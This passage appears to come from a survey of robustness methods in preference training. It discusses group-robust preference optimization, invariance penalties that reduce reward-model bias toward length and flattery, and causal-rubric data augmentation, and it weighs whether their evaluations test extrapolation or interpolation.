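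Preference training adjusts a language model to people's choices between pairs of answers, and averaging over everyone can neglect a minority. Ramesh, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF*, give more weight to groups with a high loss. When they fine-tuned a model on survey opinions from several countries, the worst-served group had a lower loss than with ordinary preference training, and the gaps between groups shrank. The test covered the same countries as the training data, so this too is interpolation. The clinical labelling task on which Fodeh and colleagues found that group DRO lowered accuracy was also interpolation.

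Work on invariance has concentrated on *reward models*, which learn from human preferences to score a language model's answers. People tend to prefer longer and more flattering answers, so a reward model may learn to favour length and flattery regardless of quality. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Reward Hacking*, add a penalty that keeps the distribution of the model's internal features similar across answers of different length or tone. Their reward models showed less bias towards length and flattery than ordinary ones on both synthetic and real data.

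Whether such a test counts as extrapolation depends on how one divides the data into groups. Preference data usually contain some good short answers and some bad long ones, so a test in which length no longer correlates with quality may only reweight existing groups, as with colour and label in the two-bit example. Balancing the groups is then an obvious alternative. A kind of flattery that never occurred in training would be outside the hull under any division.

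*Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh and colleagues, 2025) adds new examples instead of a penalty. A language model rewrites answers to change one quality that should matter, such as factual accuracy. It also produces pairs that differ only in ways that shouldn't matter, and the reward model learns to score these as ties. Average accuracy on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, rose by up to 5.4% over ordinary training. RewardBench's questions come from different sources than the training data, so the test is probably an extrapolation, though nobody controlled which relationships changed. The rewritten answers also enlarge the set of available mixtures, so the gain does not show that an invariance penalty would have done as well on the original data.
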